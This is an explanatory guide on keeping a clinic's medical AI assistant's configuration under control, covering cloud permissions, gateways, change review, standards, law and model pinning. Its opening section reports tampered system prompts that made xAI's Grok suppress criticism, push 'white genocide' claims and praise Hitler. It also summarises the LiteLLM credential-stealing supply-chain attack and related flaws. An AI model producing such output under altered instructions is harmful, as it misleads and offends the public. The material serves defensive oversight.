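Altered instructions reached Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, three times in 2025. In February, users found a line in its system prompt that told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025) and that code reviewers had missed it (eWeek). Users could find the line because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company removed it once they complained.

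On 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, and the bot began commenting on "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that it had circumvented the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks to prevent employees from editing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers.

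A worse incident began two months later, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when an update to code upstream of the bot added a set of old instructions to its prompt. The bot posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, and xAI disabled it after 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. Engineers ran experiments to find the lines responsible, which included instructions to reply "just like a human" and to reflect the tone of the post. xAI said that the model had not changed and that its other services were unaffected.

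xAI also said that it normally tests the model, the prompt and the bot's tools together before a release. A test of the approved prompt can't cover text that other code adds afterwards, though. Publishing the prompts didn't reveal the problem either. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that one of the lines xAI blamed was missing from the history of its published prompts, and recommended that xAI update the public copy automatically.

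All three explanations come from xAI, but they suggest a check that any customer can make. The clinic's application can join all the pieces of the system prompt, hash the result just before sending a request, and raise an alert if the hash differs from the approved one. A hash of the prompt file alone would miss a change like the one in July. The hash has to exclude parts that legitimately vary, such as today's date.

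### The LiteLLM gateway

A gateway is a program that sits between an organisation's applications and its model providers. It chooses the model for each request and usually stores the providers' API keys, so an intruder who controls it can redirect and read requests without access to the organisation's cloud account. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions contained code to steal credentials, and PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. Anyone who installed LiteLLM during that time without specifying a version, or whose other software installed it automatically, could have received one. LiteLLM told affected users to replace every password and key on the machine. Customers who ran the official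 Docker image, which packages the gateway with the software it needs, were safe because LiteLLM had pinned the versions inside it.

The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy's version, so a compromised copy ran in its build system. All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read the long-lived publishing credentials stored there. LiteLLM then began to separate the steps, switch to short-lived credentials and sign its releases. It also planned a waiting period before adopting new versions of third-party software.

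The rest of the year showed the opposite risk, of staying on an old version for too long.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Affected versions | Safe from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Attackers publish malicious packages | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.83.0 |
| 8 May | US government lists a database flaw as exploited | 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 | 1.83.7 |
| 8 June | US government lists a second flaw as exploited | Before 1.83.7 | 1.83.7 |
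| 13 October | Researchers publish two more flaws | Before 1.83.9 | 1.83.9 |

In March, LiteLLM advised customers to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it announced a verified later release. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* later listed a range of vulnerable versions that includes 1.82.6. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an attacker without a valid key could read the gateway's database and might be able to change it. By May, a customer who had followed the March advice and then forgotten about it would have been running software with a known and exploited flaw. Pinning a library is safe only if someone reads its security notices and updates the pinned version when needed.

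Exploiting the June flaw initially seemed to require a valid key, though a low-privilege one was enough. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that researchers then found a way around that requirement. The October flaws could give any user of the gateway administrative access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities*. Check Point, the security company that found them, recommended testing whether accounts with limited roles can exceed those limits, because the permissions in a settings file may differ from those the software enforces.

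A snapshot of an Azure deployment would not show any of this, because the deployment's settings would stay the same. If the clinic uses a gateway, the baseline should include the gateway's version and routing rules. The clinic can also compare the number of requests in the gateway's log with the host's count.

### Separate permissions for using and configuring a model

The clinic's website needs permission to send questions to a model, but not to edit the deployment. On Azure, the role `Cognitive Services OpenAI User` lets an account call a deployment, and `Cognitive Services OpenAI Contributor` also lets it create and edit deployments. Amazon Bedrock has separate permissions for calling a model (`bedrock:InvokeModel`), editing a guardrail (`bedrock:UpdateGuardrail`) and switching off request logging (`bedrock:DeleteModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration`).

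Roles offer less protection if people share API keys. Anyone who has an Azure key can use it, and the log doesn't show which person did. Customers can turn off keys for a resource, so every caller has to sign in with its own identity.

AWS administrators can also block model calls that don't name a particular guardrail, or a particular version of it. Requiring a version stops an application from switching to an older, looser one. Callers may still be able to tag their prompts so that the guardrail skips part of the text, but central enforcement can prevent this if it scans everything.

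Ideally, nobody has permanent permission to edit the live system. An engineer proposes a change in a file, a second person approves it, and an automated pipeline applies it with its own account. A separate emergency account can exist for outages, with an alert whenever someone uses it. This makes the pipeline a valuable target for attackers, as LiteLLM's was, so its credentials should expire quickly and its security scanner shouldn't be able to read them.

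### Settings that the cloud refuses

Azure Policy checks requests to create or change resources against a company's rules. It can block a request (`deny`) or allow it and report it (`audit`). For example, a company could write a rule that checks the `sku.name` of every new or edited model deployment and denies the request unless the value is `Standard` or `DataZoneStandard`.

The rule lists the deployment types it allows, because a rule that only blocked `GlobalStandard` would still let an engineer create a `GlobalBatch` or `DeveloperTier` deployment, which may also run anywhere in the world. Another rule can limit deployments to approved models, and Microsoft supplies a ready-made one.

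These rules have gaps. A new `deny` rule flags existing deployments that break it but leaves them running. A rule about deployments doesn't cover applications that use instant access, which doesn't need a deployment. A list of approved models may not stop an automatic upgrade at the clinic, because Microsoft carries out the upgrade itself. Anyone who can edit the rules can also remove them, so a company should set them at a level above the subscriptions its engineers administer.

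AWS service control policies limit what an organisation's member accounts can do, whatever permissions those accounts' administrators grant. The policies don't apply to the management account, so companies shouldn't run applications there.

Many companies use these policies to refuse requests outside approved regions, which conflicts with cross-region inference. If a company allows only Frankfurt, for example, requests through an `eu.` profile fail. Approving every region on the profile's list would fix this, but it would also let teams put databases and backups there. A narrower exception allows the other regions only for requests made through the approved inference profile, which the policy can identify with the condition `bedrock:InferenceProfileArn`.

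| What the company wants | Exception to the region rule |
|---|---|
| No cross-region inference | None |
| One approved EU profile | Other regions, only for requests through that profile |
| Global profiles too | The region value `unspecified`, only for profiles whose ID starts with `global.` |

The last row is necessary because AWS gives the region of a global request as "unspecified". A company that doesn't want global processing should leave "unspecified" off its approved list and also refuse `global.` profiles by name. One test request through each approved and forbidden profile will show whether the policy works.

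### Reviewing a change

Security notices for the gateway and libraries should start a review, as should any event that calls for a full safety test. The clinic can also hold a review every three months.

How much scrutiny a change gets should depend on the harm it could do. A suitable scheme for the clinic might look like this.

| Change | Who approves it, besides the engineer | Check before release |
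|---|---|---|
| More capacity | Nobody | All other settings match the baseline |
| New gateway or library version | Security lead | The package's signature or hash, its new defaults and a short behavioural test |
| System prompt or tools | Safety officer | Full safety test |
| Looser guardrail | Safety officer and security lead | Full safety test, with questions that the old filter blocked |
| New model version or fallback model | Safety officer | Full safety test of the main model and each fallback |
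| Wider processing scope or longer retention | Data protection officer | List of destinations and privacy assessment |

An engineer can tighten a filter immediately in an emergency, but the safety officer should review the change within a day because a stricter self-harm filter might block patients who are asking for help.

Besides the agreed limit for each topic, the clinic might require the assistant to pass a short list of critical cases every time, such as directing a suicidal patient to emergency help.

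After the tests, the clinic can release the change to a small share of patients. Each patient should stay on one version throughout a conversation. If the clinic has 2,000 conversations a day and sends 5% of them to the new version, it will have 300 to review after three days. If reviewers find no dangerous answers in them, the clinic can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/300, or 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a dangerous answer. A staged release is therefore good at finding broken formats and common mistakes, but a test with deliberately difficult questions is more likely to reveal rare dangers.

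The clinic should keep the old deployment and its guardrail running for a couple of weeks after the switch so that it can roll back. If it does roll back, it should restore the whole old configuration, because nobody has tested the old model with the new system prompt. The clinic can't roll back once the old version is retired, so it has to switch well before then. Returning to the old region doesn't delete text that the host has already stored elsewhere.

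The clinic can't approve or reject a change that the provider has already made. Its reviewers must instead decide whether to keep the assistant running during the tests, limit it to simple questions about appointments, or take it offline.

Sometimes the clinic will deliberately depart from its baseline. For example, it might accept a Medium filter on answers until 20 January because the Low setting blocks dietary advice for people with diabetes. A nurse would read the affected answers until then. The record of this exception should give the setting, the reason, the approver, the extra protection and the expiry date. After 20 January, the snapshot script should report the setting as drift again.

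### What standards ask for

This procedure follows SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies must use and other organisations often adopt voluntarily. Its controls labelled CM cover configuration management.

| Control | What it asks for | The clinic's version |
|---|---|---|
| CM-2 | An approved, current baseline | The approved configuration snapshot |
| CM-3 | Review, approval and records of changes | The approval scheme |
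| CM-4 | Analysis of a change's effects before making it | The safety test and privacy assessment |
| CM-5 | Limits on who can make changes | Separate permissions and the pipeline |
| CM-6 | Secure settings, with approval for exceptions | Cloud policies and the exception record |
| CM-8 | An inventory of components | The list of deployments, gateways and libraries |

The CM controls depend on reviewing changes before they happen, which an organisation can't do for the serving stack. Under SA-9, which covers external services, organisations set security requirements for their providers and monitor whether the providers meet them. Regular behavioural tests provide some of that monitoring.

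### What the law asks for

The EU AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed and put it into service under their own name, from deployers, who use a system professionally. The clinic could be both, because it built its own assistant around someone else's model. Most of the Act's requirements about changes apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that sort emergency patients by urgency. An assistant that gives opening hours and general information probably isn't high-risk.

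An engineer could change the assistant's intended purpose with a small edit, such as adding instructions for deciding which patients need urgent treatment. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system. The same applies to a deployer who makes a "substantial modification" to a system that was already high-risk. The Act defines this as a change that the original conformity assessment (the formal check against the Act's requirements) did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A provider that expects to change model versions therefore has good reason to describe those changes in its first assessment.

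Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and suspend it if it presents a serious risk. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The clinic's November snapshot set log retention at 90 days, which would be too short if the assistant became high-risk.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk AI systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so organisations need to check which date applies to them.

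The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies such a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Prompt edits, guardrail edits and ordinary fine-tuning fall far below that threshold.

Data protection law applies whatever the risk category. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation that needs a data protection impact assessment to review it when the risk changes. A wider processing scope or a new retention rule could change that risk. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires healthcare organisations to re-evaluate their safeguards when operational changes affect the security of electronic health information.

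### When to pin a model

The main reason to pin a model version is that patients don't get a new one before anyone has tested it. A new version may be less safe. GPT-5.2 Instant, for example, was less resistant to jailbreaks. Pinning also makes problems easier to investigate, because it rules out a version change as the cause.

The argument against pinning is that a pinned model keeps its faults. Customers who stayed on the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model would have missed an update that cut failures on OpenAI's mental health test by about 90%. Customers who wait until their version is retired also have to make a larger change, and by a deadline.

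As a rough example, suppose the clinic gets 200 difficult questions a week and its pinned model answers 5% of them unsafely. A new version might reduce that to 2% or raise it to 10%, and testing it takes three weeks, during which the assistant will answer 600 difficult questions. If the new version is better, waiting causes 18 more unsafe answers than switching at once. If it is worse, switching at once causes 30 more than waiting. On these figures, the clinic should wait if it thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that the new version is worse (18 ÷ 48).

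If the clinic could finish its tests in three days, the loss from either mistake would be only a seventh as large. A customer that pins its models should therefore keep its tests ready and start them the day a new version appears.

The choice depends mostly on whether a person checks each answer before it can do harm, and on what happens if the service stops.

| Kind of application | Suggested choice |
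|---|---|
| Experiments, or drafts that a person always checks | Alias or automatic upgrades |
| Advice that goes straight to the public | Pinned version, with prompt testing of each new one |
| Decisions that must be reproducible or that a regulator audits | Pinned version, with errors at retirement rather than an automatic replacement |
| A service whose failure would itself be dangerous | Pinned version, with a second tested model ready to take over |
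| An LLM judge that scores tests | Pinned version, changed only together with a new baseline |

The clinic's assistant belongs in the second row. On Azure, it could use `NoAutoUpgrade` and show the clinic's phone number if the deployment returns errors. The clinic should aim to move it to a tested version at least two months before the current one retires. That isn't possible with models that last only eight weeks, which is a good reason not to build a medical assistant on them.

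### What contracts promise

In their service-level agreements, the large cloud providers promise that a service will be available for a certain share of each month, and they credit the customer's bill if it isn't. The agreements don't cover whether answers stay as good or as safe as they were the month before. Providers announce model retirements, but customers seldom have a right to advance notice of changes to the serving stack or the provider's classifiers.

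A large customer may be able to negotiate notice of those changes, a minimum period of availability for a pinned version, and permission to run safety tests that contain harmful requests. A small clinic usually has to accept the standard terms, although EU data protection law gives it some help. If a company processes personal data on the clinic's behalf and has general permission to use subcontractors, it must tell the clinic about new ones so that the clinic can object.

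*Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service* (Varona, 2026) reported on 27 July that a subscriber accused Anthropic, in a proposed class action in California, of reducing access to Claude and making technical decisions that lowered its quality. *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (Shopifreaks, 2026), an item in an e-commerce newsletter, names the subscriber as Isabelo Pascual. The complaint reportedly covers people who bought Pro or Max subscriptions directly from Anthropic between 4 March and 6 May 2026.

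Pascual alleges that Anthropic charged full price while customers' allowances ran out faster at peak hours and Claude Code's reasoning got worse. Anthropic had reset usage limits and later raised them, but according to the complaint it refunded nobody for the earlier period. These allegations are unproven. Anthropic acknowledged the faults in Claude Code in its April postmortem, but that doesn't establish that it owes anyone money. The clinic would not belong to the proposed class, because it pays for an API through a cloud provider.

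A separate advertising case has progressed further. Karl Kahn and Solomon Smith say Anthropic sold its Max plans as giving 5 or 20 times more usage than Pro, although the weekly limits were not 5 or 20 times higher. Anthropic replied that the figures referred to each five-hour session and that it had explained this on its website. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*, Judge Alex Tse ruled in November 2026 that claims of deceptive advertising, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract could proceed. The ruling doesn't decide whether those claims are true.

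Tse rejected a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by changing usage limits during a billing period, because the company's terms allowed such changes. But Tse also found that the sales pages might form part of the contract, since the terms refer customers to the ordering process for details, as Infobae's *Juez permitió seguir una demanda contra Anthropic por la publicidad* (2026) reports. An organisation that relies on a sales page when choosing a service should therefore save a dated copy of it with the contract.
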